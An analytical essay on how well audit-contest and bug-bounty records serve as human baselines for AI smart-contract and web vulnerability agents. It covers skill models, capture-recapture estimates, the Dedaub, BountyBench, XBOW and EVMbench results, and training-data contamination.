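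Bug bounties pay for each valid report separately, so they show how unevenly people find bugs without the exaggeration that a shared prize pool adds. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) reviews data from 61 programmes on the bounty platform HackerOne over 23 months and from Facebook's own programme over 45 months. The 7% of participants with ten or more paid bugs received 1,622 bounties, or 39% of the total. On HackerOne, the top 1% was six people, who averaged 27 bounties each. At the time, HackerOne advertised more than 300,000 sign-ups, including inactive accounts and people who had never found a bug.

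The output of those six people depends on hours worked as well as skill, and the data do not include hours. Trail of Bits suspects that some top accounts are teams, or professionals who keep automated scanners ready for new programmes. Trail of Bits also sells the security reviews it recommends in place of bounties, but the concentration is large and is measured from payment data.

Auditors' career records show that winnings are a poor guide to the number of flaws found. Sherlock publishes profiles that add up an auditor's winnings across several platforms. The table below lists six of them in order of all-time rank: *xuwinnie*, *Al-Qa-qa*, *0xSmartContract*, *peanuts*, *0xrex* and *ch0bu*. The figures come from different dates and the six are not a random sample, so the table gives only a rough idea of the curve.

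| All-time rank | Career earnings | Paid contests | Average per paid contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $743,700 | 12 | $61,975 |
| 126 | $87,360 | 31 | $2,818 |
| 137 | $73,000 | 112 | $652 |
| 318 | $29,610 | 94 | $315 |
| 511 | $16,200 | 24 | $675 |
| 1,356 | $1,670 | 30 | $56 |

Earnings fall by a factor of 52 between ranks 126 and 1,356, but auditors with very different earnings can have similar numbers of High findings. The auditor ranked 8th, xuwinnie, earned 46 times as much as the auditor ranked 511th, yet both profiles list 28 Highs. Adding the five from the zkSync contest, which xuwinnie's profile leaves out, would raise that count only to 33. The auditor ranked 318th has 49 Highs and 95 Mediums.

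The zkSync prize accounts for about two thirds of xuwinnie's career earnings. The career total may be inaccurate, because it matches the sum of the listed prizes only if the 73,717 OP (a cryptocurrency) won in one contest are counted as a dollar each.

### How long people compete

Of the 1,323 people Code4rena paid in 2023, 927 (70%) had never earned anything on the platform before, though some of them may have had long records elsewhere. Code4rena allowed for such experience by letting auditors in the top 50 at Sherlock, Cantina or Immunefi ask to skip the report limits it placed on newcomers.

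Sherlock's profiles show that some people compete for years, but they count only contests in which the auditor earned money. For example, xuwinnie has 12 payouts, all between May 2023 and July 2024. The number of contests xuwinnie entered without earning anything is unknown, so the 12 payouts give a minimum for experience but not a success rate. The same is true of the auditor with 112 payouts. This is a serious gap for a baseline, because an evaluator who wants auditors who have entered at least 20 contests can select only those who were paid in at least 20.

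Consensys Diligence observed that many skilled contestants use contests to prove themselves and then concentrate on solo audits. After winning the zkSync contest, xuwinnie expected to lose interest in contests with small prize pools and spend more time on private work. If the best contestants keep leaving for better-paid work, contest results will understate what professional auditors can do.

Self-selection can also raise the standard. People choose code they think they can break, so those who enter a contest on an unusual system may be much better at that kind of code than a typical auditor. Readers can't tell from a leaderboard which of these opposing effects is larger. An AI that beats the entrants has beaten the people who were available and interested that month, and would not necessarily beat the profession as a whole.

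### Simultaneous contests and unrecorded effort

The 2023 contests on Code4rena lasted a combined 966 days, so on average between two and three were open at any time on that platform alone. In *On The Limitations of Audit Competitions*, the Runtime Verification critique that is the source of the count of ten simultaneous contests, Len (2024) worries that some of them might attract only junior researchers. The four most recent contests he looked at averaged 5,342 lines of code each. An auditor who tried to cover ten contests of that size in three weeks would have about two days for each.

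This dilution can make an AI look stronger than it is. Suppose 40 strong auditors are active and ten of them are better than a certain agent. If all 40 enter one contest and perform to their ability, the agent comes 11th. If they spread themselves evenly over ten contests, each contest gets four of them, on average one of the four is better than the agent, and the same agent comes about second. An agent can also enter all ten contests without giving less attention to any of them, if someone pays for the computing.

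The same auditor's results can vary widely within a month. In October 2023, the month of the zkSync win, xuwinnie also came 35th in the NextGen contest, earning $311 for two Highs and two Mediums. xuwinnie may have spent only a few spare hours on NextGen, or its flaws may have been easy and many people found them. Without a record of hours, an evaluator cannot tell whether 35th place reflects this auditor's typical performance, and an AI that came 34th could accurately be described as having beaten the winner of the biggest prize in the field.

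Asking people afterwards how long they worked helps only a little, since Len regards self-reported hours as unreliable. Pay can be a rough sign of effort. In some of its contests, Code4rena designated professional researchers as leads, who shared a separate pool according to how many of the flaws they found and lost their share if they ranked too low. Their results are probably closer to a full attempt than the average entrant's, though the sum at stake doesn't show how many hours they worked.

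Team entries also make individual skill harder to measure, because Code4rena did not track which team member had found what. Members could file reports under their own names in the same contest as well, so one person's work could appear in two rows of the results. A team's total accurately measures what the group achieved but overstates what one expert can do alone, so an agent that loses to a team of four may still be better than each member.

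Multiple accounts held by one person distort the awards and also inflate the number of entrants used to calculate the AI's percentile. Ten unused accounts would move an AI in 20th place from the top 20% of 100 entrants to the top 18% of 110. Identity checks were optional for most Code4rena entrants until March 2026, when the platform began to require them for anyone whose lifetime earnings passed $1,000. Accounts that never earn anything don't reach that sum, so the requirement does least to correct the count of these accounts, which is the most doubtful part of the total.

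### Estimating skill from who found what

Some of these problems become less serious if the evaluator ignores rank and money and works from the findings. For an audit contest, the evaluator can make a table with a row for each entrant and a column for each accepted flaw, entering 1 if the entrant found the flaw and 0 otherwise. Exam designers use item response models on such tables to estimate each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. The evaluator can apply them here by treating each flaw as a question.

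The simplest version has one parameter for each flaw, its difficulty, and one for each entrant, their latent skill (underlying ability, which nobody can observe directly):

P(find) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(skill − difficulty))).

Skill and difficulty are on the same scale. An entrant whose skill equals a flaw's difficulty has a 50% chance of finding it, and each extra point of skill multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

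If three flaws have difficulties of −1, 0 and 2, an entrant with a skill of 1 has an 88% chance of finding the first, 73% the second and 27% the third. An entrant with a skill of −1 has chances of 50%, 27% and 5%.

Estimation finds the skills and difficulties that make the table most probable. If the three difficulties are already known and an entrant found two of the flaws, the best estimate of skill is the value at which the expected number of finds is exactly two. That value is 1.24, which gives the entrant chances of 90%, 78% and 32% of finding the three flaws. But three flaws are very little evidence. The standard error is about 1.4, so a 95% interval runs roughly from −1.6 to 4.1 and covers almost everyone from a weak entrant to a brilliant one. With 20 flaws that the entrant has an even chance of finding, the standard error falls to about 0.45.

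This model gives an entrant who found two of the three flaws the same score whichever two they were. If everyone in a contest looked for every flaw, the model therefore ranks them in the same order as plain recall. It improves on recall when the evaluator combines contests, because finding half of a hard set of flaws then counts for more than finding half of an easy set.

The model can put two contests on one scale only if some people entered both. If those people find 60% of the flaws in one contest and 20% in the other, the second contest's flaws are probably harder to find. Few of Code4rena's many newcomers provide this overlap. For someone who found no flaws, the best-fitting skill is minus infinity. Analysts usually deal with this by assuming that skills follow a bell curve, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average. Rating systems such as TrueSkill have similar problems with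 short records.

The model estimates difficulty from how many people found a flaw and how skilled they were, so it does not need the judge's severity rating, which is a poor guide to difficulty. Code4rena's 2023 totals work out to $528 for each accepted High report and $651 for each accepted Medium, even though a High is worth more than three times as much as a Medium with the same number of finders. Highs must have had more finders on average, or appeared more often in contests where a share was worth less.

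The model also assumes that, given a person's skill, their chance of finding one flaw does not depend on which others they found. Specialists break this assumption. An auditor who knows lending systems well may find all the flaws in the lending code and none elsewhere, so a single number for skill describes that person badly.

### Separating "did not look" from "looked and missed"

An exam candidate has normally seen every question. An auditor may never open the file that contains a flaw, and the table records a 0 either way. The chance of a recorded find is really a product:

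P(recorded find) = P(looked) × P(find, given that they looked).

A flaw's estimated difficulty can depend heavily on how many entrants examined the relevant code. In the contest described in *Shuttle*, only 13 of 896 researchers reported one High-severity flaw. If all 896 examined that code and had roughly equal skill, the success rate was 1.5%, and the flaw's difficulty was 4.2 points above their skill. If only 50 examined it, the rate was 26%, and the difficulty was about one point above their skill. The published count is consistent with both cases, so an AI that finds the flaw could have done something very few reviewers managed, or something about a quarter of them did.

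Analysts often decide how to count entrants who found nothing without noticing that they have made a choice. Consensys Diligence's figure for top auditors' solo finds leaves out contests where they found nothing, which treats complete failure as absence and makes people look better than they are. Counting every registered account as a serious attempt makes people look worse than they are. Running the model both ways gives a range, and if an AI's position changes greatly across that range, the contest does not establish how the AI compares with people.

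Rejected reports can narrow the range. An entrant who filed a mistaken report about one component had looked at it, so a 0 for another flaw in the same component is probably a real miss. This check is possible for many Code4rena contests because their submissions are published. It cannot identify entrants who read a component carefully and filed nothing.

Counting flaws in unread code as misses can reverse a comparison between a person and an agent. Suppose a contest has six flaws, each with a difficulty of 0. An auditor reads half of the code, which contains three of the flaws, and finds two. An agent reads all of the code and finds three of the six, which gives it an estimated skill of 0. If the table counts the three flaws in the unread half as misses, the auditor has found two of six and has an estimated skill of −0.7, below the agent. If the table leaves those three out, the auditor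 has found two of three and has an estimated skill of 0.7, above the agent.

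## What contest and bounty records leave out

The table of entrants and findings omits flaws that everyone missed, so skill estimates based on the table ignore them. The answer key omits them too, yet evaluators later use it to score AI systems as if it listed every flaw in the code.

### A perfect score that no individual earned

The entrants as a group find 100% of the answer key, because the key contains only what they found. Individual entrants find much less of it. The winner of Code4rena's Numoen contest, for example, reported three of the seven serious flaws, or 43%.

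*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* tested 26 agent configurations on EVMbench's flaws in February and March 2026. The best configuration found 47.5% of them, and the paper warns developers that an agent scan alone would miss more than half. That warning is reasonable for someone deciding whether to deploy a contract, but the result is weak evidence about how agents compare with individual auditors. The agent was measured against the combined findings of a whole field of people, most of whom probably found a smaller share than it did. A fair comparison needs the share of flaws that individual entrants found in the same 40 contests.

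Even individual recall favours human entrants, because flaws that only one entrant finds are added to the answer key, while flaws that only an agent finds are not. Suppose some code has ten flaws. An auditor finds four, and the rest of the field finds six, including two of the auditor's four. The key then has eight flaws, and the auditor's recall is 50%. If the auditor had not entered and an agent later found the same four flaws, the key would have only six flaws, the agent would match two of them, and its recall would be 33%. True recall is 40% in both cases, since each found four of the ten flaws.

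An evaluator can remove this advantage by scoring each person only on flaws that someone else also found. The auditor's recall then falls to 33%, the same as the agent's. The correction affects strong auditors most because they have the most solo findings.

Another option is to build the answer key from real attacks, so that it does not depend on what auditors noticed. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* also assembled 22 incidents from after mid-February 2026 in which attackers exploited a live contract and caused a confirmed loss. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws behind them. However, this key has only one flaw per incident, and an agent that finds a different flaw in the same code still gets no credit.

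### Judging errors and false reports

A judge's mistakes stay in the answer key after the contest ends. If the judge wrongly rejects a report, an agent that later finds the same flaw appears to have raised a false alarm. If the judge wrongly accepts one, every agent that correctly ignores it loses recall. Evaluators can catch some wrong rejections by checking an agent's unmatched findings against the contest's rejected submissions. A match identifies a dispute worth rereading, though it does not prove that the flaw is real.

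Severity ratings also affect recall, because most keys include only flaws above a certain severity. When a judge downgrades a Medium to a minor issue, the flaw drops out of the key, and recall rises for everyone who missed it.

Recall also doesn't count false reports. Suppose an auditor files seven reports and finds five of ten known flaws, while an agent files 200 and finds eight. The agent has higher recall, 80% to 50%, but somebody has to read its other 192 reports. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* acknowledges that current benchmarks, including its own, do not penalise false positives, and concludes that agents are probably further from practical usefulness than their scores suggest. The Ethereum Foundation's *Triage is the product* (2026), a guide to searching code with agents, treats telling real flaws from convincing false reports as the main difficulty.

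Calculating precision from the answer key would not solve this, because some of the 192 unmatched reports may describe real flaws that the contest missed, and only a reviewer can tell them apart from the false ones. An approach that needs less reviewing is to limit everyone to the same number of reports and count the valid ones. The agent then has to pick the findings it is most confident in, as a person does when writing reports takes time.

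### Dedaub's blind comparison

Dedaub, a company that sells smart-contract audits, has measured how much its own auditors missed. Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit* (27 November 2026) describes an experiment on eight audits that the company completed before its auditors began using AI. Six covered code in Solidity, a common language for Ethereum contracts, one covered code in Move, and one was for the TON blockchain. Each audit took two to four auditors 4 to 30 working days. The reports listed 61 serious flaws (8 critical, 14 high and 39 medium).

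Dedaub gave AI agents the code without the reports or any hints. Some agents were a leading model with one short prompt, and others were long pipelines that mapped the code, searched it in parallel and tried to prove each finding. An AI matcher paired the agents' findings with the items in the human reports. For each agent, staff triaged the ten most severe findings per audit and manually reviewed any rated medium or above.

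The agents together found 32 of the 61 serious flaws, or 52%. They also found 16 serious flaws that the auditors had missed, two of high severity and 14 of medium severity. Under a fixed answer key based on the auditors' findings, the agents would have received no credit for those 16, and the human score would have stayed at 100%.

The 52% depends heavily on how Dedaub rated the flaws' severity and on one audit. The agents found 17 of the 22 critical and high flaws (77%) but only 15 of the 39 medium ones. If Dedaub had originally rated ten of the missed mediums as low, the agents would have scored 63%. They found nine of the 28 serious flaws in the Move audit, and without that audit they would have scored about 70%.

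Dedaub ran the experiment twice, in June 2026 and again about four months later with newer models. On the six Solidity audits, which had 22 serious flaws, the median agent's recall rose from 23% to 45% (from about five flaws to ten). The share found by at least one agent rose from 59% to 73% (about three more flaws). The median agent improved much more than the agents' combined coverage did, probably because it was catching up on flaws that other agents could already find.

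The best purpose-built agent reached 60% in the second run. The heaviest pipeline, which scored highest, cost about $756 per 10,000 lines of code, compared with $13 to $22 for a single prompt to a leading model. But Dedaub had rerun that pipeline on only four of the Solidity audits, so its score may not be comparable with the others.

Dedaub ran each agent only once, and with 22 flaws, one lucky find raises a score by 4.5 percentage points. Repeated runs would probably find more flaws. The internet company Cloudflare found that one run of its AI bug-hunting tool caught only about half the bugs that several runs caught, and tended to find the simpler ones. The pooled 73% includes some of this benefit because it combines many agents.

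The company also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells human audits and Mansouri concludes that AI agents cannot yet audit contracts on their own. Its staff wrote the original reports and also reviewed the agents' extra findings. Each extra flaw they accepted was one their own firm had missed, so they had a reason to be strict, which makes it less likely that the figure of 16 is inflated.

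### Estimating the flaws nobody found

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and checking what share of a second catch has marks. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) traces the use of this method for software faults to 1992. Each reviewer's list of faults serves as a catch, and a fault on two lists counts as recaptured.

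Dedaub's counts are enough for such an estimate, although the calculation here is not the company's own. If the auditors found n₁ flaws, the agents found n₂, and m were on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 61 × 48 / 32 ≈ 92.

The agents found 48 serious flaws, including 32 that the auditors also found and 16 new ones. Those 32 are 52% of the flaws that the auditors found. If the agents also found 52% of all serious flaws, there would be about 92 in total. The agents and auditors together found 77, so both would have missed about 15. The auditors' recall would be 66%, rather than the 100% that results from treating their reports as a complete list.

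*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) applies a small-sample version of the formula, (n₁+1)(n₂+1)/(m+1) − 1, to two computer-generated lists of links. For the counts here, this version gives 91, with a 95% interval of roughly 79 to 103 from chance alone. The formula also assumes independent searches, which is a bigger problem than chance.

Auditors and agents probably find many of the same easy flaws and miss many of the same hard ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of total flaws too low. Suppose there are 50 easy flaws that each side has a 90% chance of finding, and 50 hard ones that each has a 20% chance of finding. On average, each side finds 55 flaws, and 42.5 of these are found by both. The formula then gives 55 × 55 / 42.5, or about 71 flaws, instead of 100.

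Dedaub's figures show some of this effect. The agents did much better on high-severity flaws than on medium ones, and so did the auditors, judging by how few high-severity flaws the agents added. Estimating each severity level separately reduces the distortion:

| Severity | Found by auditors | Also found by agents | New from agents | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
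| High | 14 | 11 | 2 | 17 |
| Medium | 39 | 15 | 14 | 75 |
| All, estimated together | 61 | 32 | 16 | 92 |

The three separate estimates add up to about 100, eight more than the combined estimate. The true total may be even higher, because flaws of the same severity also vary in difficulty. Mansouri observes that the medium-severity flaws the agents missed tended to involve business logic, accounting or the project's specification. But if auditors and agents specialise in different kinds of flaw, their findings overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

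Treating each agent as a separate catch would not solve the problem, because agents resemble one another. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, says that models trained on similar data and aimed at the same target may add little variety. Dedaub's agents seem to have overlapped a great deal. Over eight audits, each found about nine new serious flaws on average (about 1.1 per audit), but all of them together found only 16.

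The triage rule probably lowers the estimate as well. Mansouri describes the matcher as pairing every finding with the human reports, but staff looked for new flaws only among each agent's ten most severe findings. Real flaws below the top ten could therefore count as matches but not as discoveries. Each extra discovery would add about 1.9 to the estimate, so ten more would raise it from 92 to 111. If the ten-finding limit also applied to matches, it would have reduced both counts and could have raised or lowered the estimate.

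Errors in checking could also change the estimate. If four of the 16 new flaws were really minor, it would fall to 84. If the matcher had failed to match two of them to human reports that described them differently, it would fall to 86. The figure of 92 is rough and more likely to be low than high.

Earlier work on software inspections reached similar conclusions. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough and the models substantially underestimated the number of defects. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also attribute underestimates to unmet assumptions and propose a correction based on past experience.

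An audit contest has dozens of entrants, which allows for better models. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), which used capture–recapture to predict the total number of bugs in software tested by paid crowds, describes models in which bugs differ in how easy they are to find, workers differ in ability, or both. A widely used estimator for bugs of unequal difficulty is

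N = D + f₁² / (2 × f₂),

where D is the number of different flaws found, f₁ the number with exactly one finder and f₂ the number with exactly two. If a contest has 20 accepted flaws, eight with one finder and four with two, the estimate is 20 + 64/8 = 28. The crowd's recall is then 71% instead of 100%.

This estimator relies on the counts that the prize rules distort most. If one person reports a solo finding from two accounts, the finding moves from f₁ to f₂ and the estimate falls. An auditor who skips a common flaw to save time can have the opposite effect. Evaluators should therefore remove suspected duplicate accounts before using the formula, and report the result as a range.

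### What bug bounties record

A bounty record describes a successful search and usually gives the payout, but it omits the people who searched and found nothing, and how long anyone spent. Suppose two programmes each confirm five flaws in a year. Ten people searched for 20 hours each in the first, and 500 people searched for 20 hours each in the second. That is one flaw per 40 hours of searching in the first programme and one per 2,000 in the second. An AI that finds a flaw in the second may have done something much harder, but the two programmes' public records could look identical.

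Bounties record less about duplicates than audit contests do. Under HackerOne's *Report States*, a report also counts as a duplicate if the customer already knew about the flaw. HackerOne's *Severity* advises sponsors to treat later reports covered by the same fix as duplicates or pay much less for them. The second person to find a flaw may be as skilled as the first but gets little or no money. Once the sponsor fixes the flaw, nobody else can find it, so the overlap needed for capture–recapture never builds up. Rewarding the first finder also favours an automated system that can search around the clock.

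Sponsors set bounty prices, so two companies could pay different sums for similar flaws. GitHub, for example, uses its own severity guidelines instead of the standard CVSS scores, and at least two of its engineers have to agree on the amount. Prices also change as tools improve. Sprague expects it to become harder to earn money from routine findings, although HackerOne's total payouts rose 26% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier. A fall in someone's earnings could therefore reflect lower prices for the flaws they specialise in.

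Bounty hunters also dispute sponsors' decisions, and a wrongly closed report looks the same in the record as a failed one. In TechTarget's *Researchers criticize HackerOne over triage, mediation woes*, several researchers complained of waiting months for responses and of a mediation process that rarely favoured them. Their complaints do not establish how often sponsors are wrong.

### BountyBench

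*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2025) turned past bounties into a test for AI agents. It used rebuilt versions of 25 real software systems containing 40 flaws, for which sponsors had paid between $10 and $30,485 each. Agents had up to three attempts at each of three tasks per flaw: finding it without being told what it was, exploiting it with a description, and fixing it.

In the detection task, an agent had to produce a working demonstration of a flaw. The evaluators ran it on the original system and on versions that each had one known flaw fixed. If the demonstration worked on the original but failed on a fixed version, it had evidently used the flaw fixed in that version. The evaluators also accepted demonstrations that caused certain kinds of visible damage, such as making the server unavailable, so agents had some chance of credit for an unlisted flaw. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge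 that the main check covers only flaws they had already added.

The best agent in 2025, OpenAI's Codex CLI with the o3 model, found five of the 40 flaws (12.5%). The other seven agents each found two at most. Agents did much better when given a description of the flaw, with top scores of 67.5% for exploitation and 90% for repair. Codex CLI with o3 refused to proceed on safety grounds 14.1% of the time, so its scores may understate what the model could do. The models are now several generations old, so these results are only of historical interest.

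BountyBench also added up the bounties for the flaws each agent found. Three agents found two flaws each, but their totals were $1,025, $1,350 and $2,400, only because sponsors had paid different amounts for those flaws. The top agent found five flaws worth $3,720, about thirty times its model costs of roughly $123, but all five would have been duplicates in the live programmes.

The paper's $9,700 total for detection adds up the bounties credited to all eight agents. If two agents found the same flaw, its bounty counts twice, while a live programme would normally have paid it only once. There is also no human success rate to compare with the 12.5%. All 40 flaws were in the benchmark because people had found them, so people score 100% by selection, as the crowd does in an audit contest.

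### XBOW on HackerOne's leaderboard

XBOW is a start-up whose AI system, also called XBOW, searches web applications for flaws. In June 2025 the company announced that the system had reached first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. In August, Waisman (2025) reported in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the system had also ranked first worldwide for the second quarter, and considered this proof that AI could perform "at the highest level of security research".

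HackerOne ranks people by reputation points. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, a report earns 7 points when the sponsor triages it (accepts it for action) or resolves it. A bounty adds 10 to 50 points, depending on how it compares with the programme's other bounties, but a programme's first ten bounties initially add only 10 each. Some duplicates earn 2 points, and merely informative reports earn none. Reports judged "not applicable" usually subtract 5 points, and spam subtracts 10.

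Under these rules, a flaw in the highest price band earns 57 points and one in the lowest earns 17, so four flaws in the lowest band earn more (68 points) than one in the highest. Submitting many reports can raise a score even without bounties. If every report earns either 7 points or a 5-point penalty, someone gains points overall if sponsors accept more than 42% of their reports. However, HackerOne limits the number of reports from people whose reputation has dropped.

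XBOW's volume was high. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* counts nearly 1,060 submissions, and gives a status for 1,044 of them:

| Status | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged but not resolved | 303 |
| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or pending | 158 |

Sponsors had accepted 433 (49%) of the 886 reports that were no longer new or pending. Counting duplicates as real flaws raises the share to 72%. The company's statement that sponsors confirmed every submission as a real security issue is inconsistent with these numbers, since 245 reports were classified as informative or not applicable.

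Most of the 303 triaged reports went to programmes that generally pay no bounties and had acknowledged the flaw but not fixed it. Under HackerOne's current rules, the 433 accepted reports would be worth at most 3,031 points before any points for bounties, and 70% of those points would come from unresolved reports. HackerOne takes back the 7 points for a triaged report if it is later closed unresolved, and some unpaid programmes do not award points. The rules may have been different in 2025.

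The severity of the findings is less clear. XBOW reports that sponsors classified 54 of its submissions over 90 days as critical, 242 as high, 524 as medium and 65 as low. These total 885, more than twice the number of accepted reports, so many must be duplicates or reports that sponsors did not accept. HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins told CyberScoop, in *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, that the system had a score of around 17, which reflected a focus on flaws of low to medium severity. The score is presumably an average per report, because three accepted reports would earn more than 17 points in total.

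XBOW also chose its targets from hundreds of thousands on HackerOne, using software it built to rank them by signs such as the technology in use and the number of pages that accepted input. It grouped near-identical sites to avoid repeating work. Human bounty hunters choose their targets too, but few can scan thousands of web applications at once. XBOW's security team reviewed the findings before submission, as HackerOne required for automated tools.

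HackerOne's ranking compared XBOW, a funded company, with individuals. HackerOne responded by separating the two, as Prins explains in *Hacking in the Age of AI*. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, told CyberScoop that the system had so far earned less in bounties than it cost to run. A person who had to cover the same costs might have stopped long before reaching first place.

Still, XBOW reported flaws in live systems, and the owners, who had strong reason to reject bad reports, accepted more than 400. The flaws were unlikely to be in its training data, so memorised answers are much less of a concern than in a test based on old contests. XBOW was also at a disadvantage against established competitors because it had no backlog of reports from earlier quarters that could earn points once sponsors processed them. The record is good evidence that in 2025 an AI system, with a company's support, could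 find large numbers of real flaws in web applications.

XBOW's place in HackerOne's US ranking is poor evidence that it was more skilled than the people ranked below it. Judging that would require knowing how many targets each competitor tried, for how long, and how often they failed. The ranking also doesn't cover every American competitor, because people have to opt in by selecting their country, according to HackerOne's *Leaderboards*. HackerOne's separate ranking based only on high and critical findings would have been a better test of whether XBOW matched the best human researchers on serious flaws, though it also rewards volume.

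## Contamination of the models and of the human field

XBOW searched live systems for flaws that nobody had written about. Most comparisons between AI and contest entrants instead use contests that ended months or years earlier, whose accepted findings are already public. A model may have read those findings in training. Many entrants in recent contests also worked with AI, so their results do not show what people can do alone.

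### How contest answers get into training data

Training data gathered from public web pages could accidentally include Code4rena's published findings, and researchers also collect them deliberately. *On the Shoulders of Giants* describes the GiAnt corpus, which contains 7,711 findings that a language model extracted from 388 Code4rena reports published between 2021 and 2025. The records cover the faulty code, the consequences and the recommended fix. The extraction process discarded any record that shared less than 60% of its wording with the original, so the remaining records are close to the judges' published text.

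The paper calls Code4rena's reports ideal for both evaluating and fine-tuning language models. But if one group tunes an auditing model on the reports and another tests that model on EVMbench, which draws on the same archive, the model has already been trained on the answers. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this has happened. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets and synthetic text, which could easily include audit reports.

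A model that has learned common types of flaw from other contests has gained ordinary expertise, as human auditors do by studying old reports. But it has an unfair advantage if it has seen the answers to the contest used in the test, which the original entrants could not have seen.

Even a modest amount of memorisation can change a placement. If a model remembers a share m of the answer key and finds a share r of the remaining flaws by analysis, its measured recall is

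m + (1 − m) × r.

An agent that can find 30% of flaws by analysis and remembers 20% of the answer key scores 44%. The winner of Code4rena's Numoen contest found 43%, so memory alone would move this agent from well behind the winner to slightly ahead.

Contamination could have a larger effect on prize money. A flaw gets its own entry in the published report whether one person or 20 people found it, so a model may have memorised both kinds equally well. But under the final version of Code4rena's formula, which uses a factor of 0.85, a High is worth 10 shares to a sole finder and about 0.02 shares to each of 20 finders. Under the older factor of 0.9, each of the 20 would get about 0.07. If an agent finds rare flaws nearly as often as common ones in old contests but not in new ones, memorisation is a likely explanation.

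### What the EVMbench re-evaluation found

About 36 of EVMbench's 40 repositories come from contests that ended before August 2025. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists August 2025 as the training data cutoff for Claude Opus 4.6, the agent with the highest detection score in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*. Most of the 120 flaws were therefore old enough to be in the model's training data.

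To get a clean comparison, the re-evaluation added the 22 attacks on live contracts described earlier. All of them happened after every tested model was released, and release dates are a safer dividing line than stated training cutoffs. Eight of the 26 agent configurations attempted the detection task on these attacks, and the table shows five of those eight. The middle column, calculated from the paper's results, gives the share of contest codebases in which the agent found at least one listed flaw.

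| Agent | Contest flaws found | Contest codebases with at least one flaw found | Later incidents detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.5% | 75% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.2% | 60% | 55% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, high effort | 22.5% | 48% | 59% |
| GLM-5 | 20.8% | 48% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with added tools | 37.5% | 77% | 30% |

If memorisation explained most of the contest scores, agents should have done worse on incidents they could not have seen. Four of these five agents found a larger share of the flaws in the incidents than in the contests. But each incident has one listed flaw, while a contest codebase has three on average, so an agent that reports only the most obvious serious flaw could score 100% on an incident and 33% on a contest. Four of the five did worse on the incidents when scored by whether they found at least one flaw, but this measure favours the contests,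 because a codebase with three flaws gives an agent three chances. Since the two measures give opposite results and each is biased, the detection figures are weak evidence for or against memorisation.

The sample is also small. Opus 4.6's 65% is 13 of the 20 incidents that produced a usable grade. A 95% interval runs from about 43% to 82%, which includes the model's contest score. Most configurations ran only once on each task.

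The exploitation results look more damaging. The best agent in the re-evaluation scored 61.1% on 16 contest tasks, and EVMbench's developers had earlier reported 72.2%. Five agents each made one attempt at each of the 22 incidents, with a six-hour limit, and all 110 attempts failed. In The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close': BlockSec challenges EVMBench on AI auditing* (2026), Yajin Zhou, a co-founder of the security company BlockSec and one of the paper's authors, contrasts the 72% with the 0%.

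Memorisation could explain part of that gap, but the two tests also differed in difficulty. In the contest tasks, agents worked on a small local blockchain and got partial credit for taking some of the funds. In the incident tasks, they worked on a copy of the real blockchain from just before the attack, had to gather information themselves, and passed only if they ended with a net profit. So even an agent with no memory of any contest could do well on the first test and fail the second.

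The 110 failures are weaker evidence than 110 independent failures would be, because the agents all faced the same 22 incidents. An agent with a one-in-eight chance of exploiting each incident would still fail all 22 about 5% of the time. The result shows that early-2026 agents were poor at this task under these conditions, but those models are now several generations old.

The paper acknowledges that it has no direct evidence of memorisation, and some of its results count against it. Detection rates averaged 4% on three contest tasks from 2024, although the contests were well over a year old when the newer models came out. If those models were trained on the published findings, they mostly failed to use them.

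A better test would compare two models with different training cutoffs on contests from before both cutoffs and on contests held between them. Suppose the older model finds 40% of flaws in the earlier contests and 30% in the later ones, while the newer model finds 50% and 48%. The newer model's lead grows from 10 points to 18, and the extra 8 points are a rough estimate of how much exposure to the later contests raised its score. EVMbench has only about four repositories from after August 2025, too few to measure an effect of that size.

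Even the clean incidents may no longer be clean for current models. Every incident predates the end of the experiments on 8 March 2026, and Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for Fable 5.1. The evaluators also published their data, so anyone who runs a current model on the same 22 incidents can't assume that it hasn't seen them.

Researchers still use the original tasks. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (September 2026) runs agents on the same 120 flaws with and without a library of auditing instructions. Contamination does less harm in this kind of study because both scores come from the same model with the same training data. It could still hide part of the benefit, since instructions cannot improve the score on flaws the agent already finds through memorization. Comparing either score with the original contestants' scores would be much riskier.

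### Checking for memorised answers

Evaluators can test for memorisation directly. *Sifting the Noise* (2026), which tests whether agents can recognise false alarms from code-scanning software, gave three models only the names of test files and asked whether each file contained a flaw. The models were right between 49.8% and 51.6% of the time, about what guessing would produce, so they probably had not memorised a list of file names and answers. They might still have recognised the code itself.

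A second check, a search of 15,636 records of the agents' work, found no remarks about having seen the tests before. This is weak evidence, because a model can use something it remembers without mentioning it. A third, stronger check tested how well the agent filtered false alarms in code from five projects, dating from 10 to 12 months after the model's training cutoff. The agent scored 95.5% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, so it did not need memorised answers to do this task well. The result may not carry over to the different task of finding unknown flaws in a large codebase.

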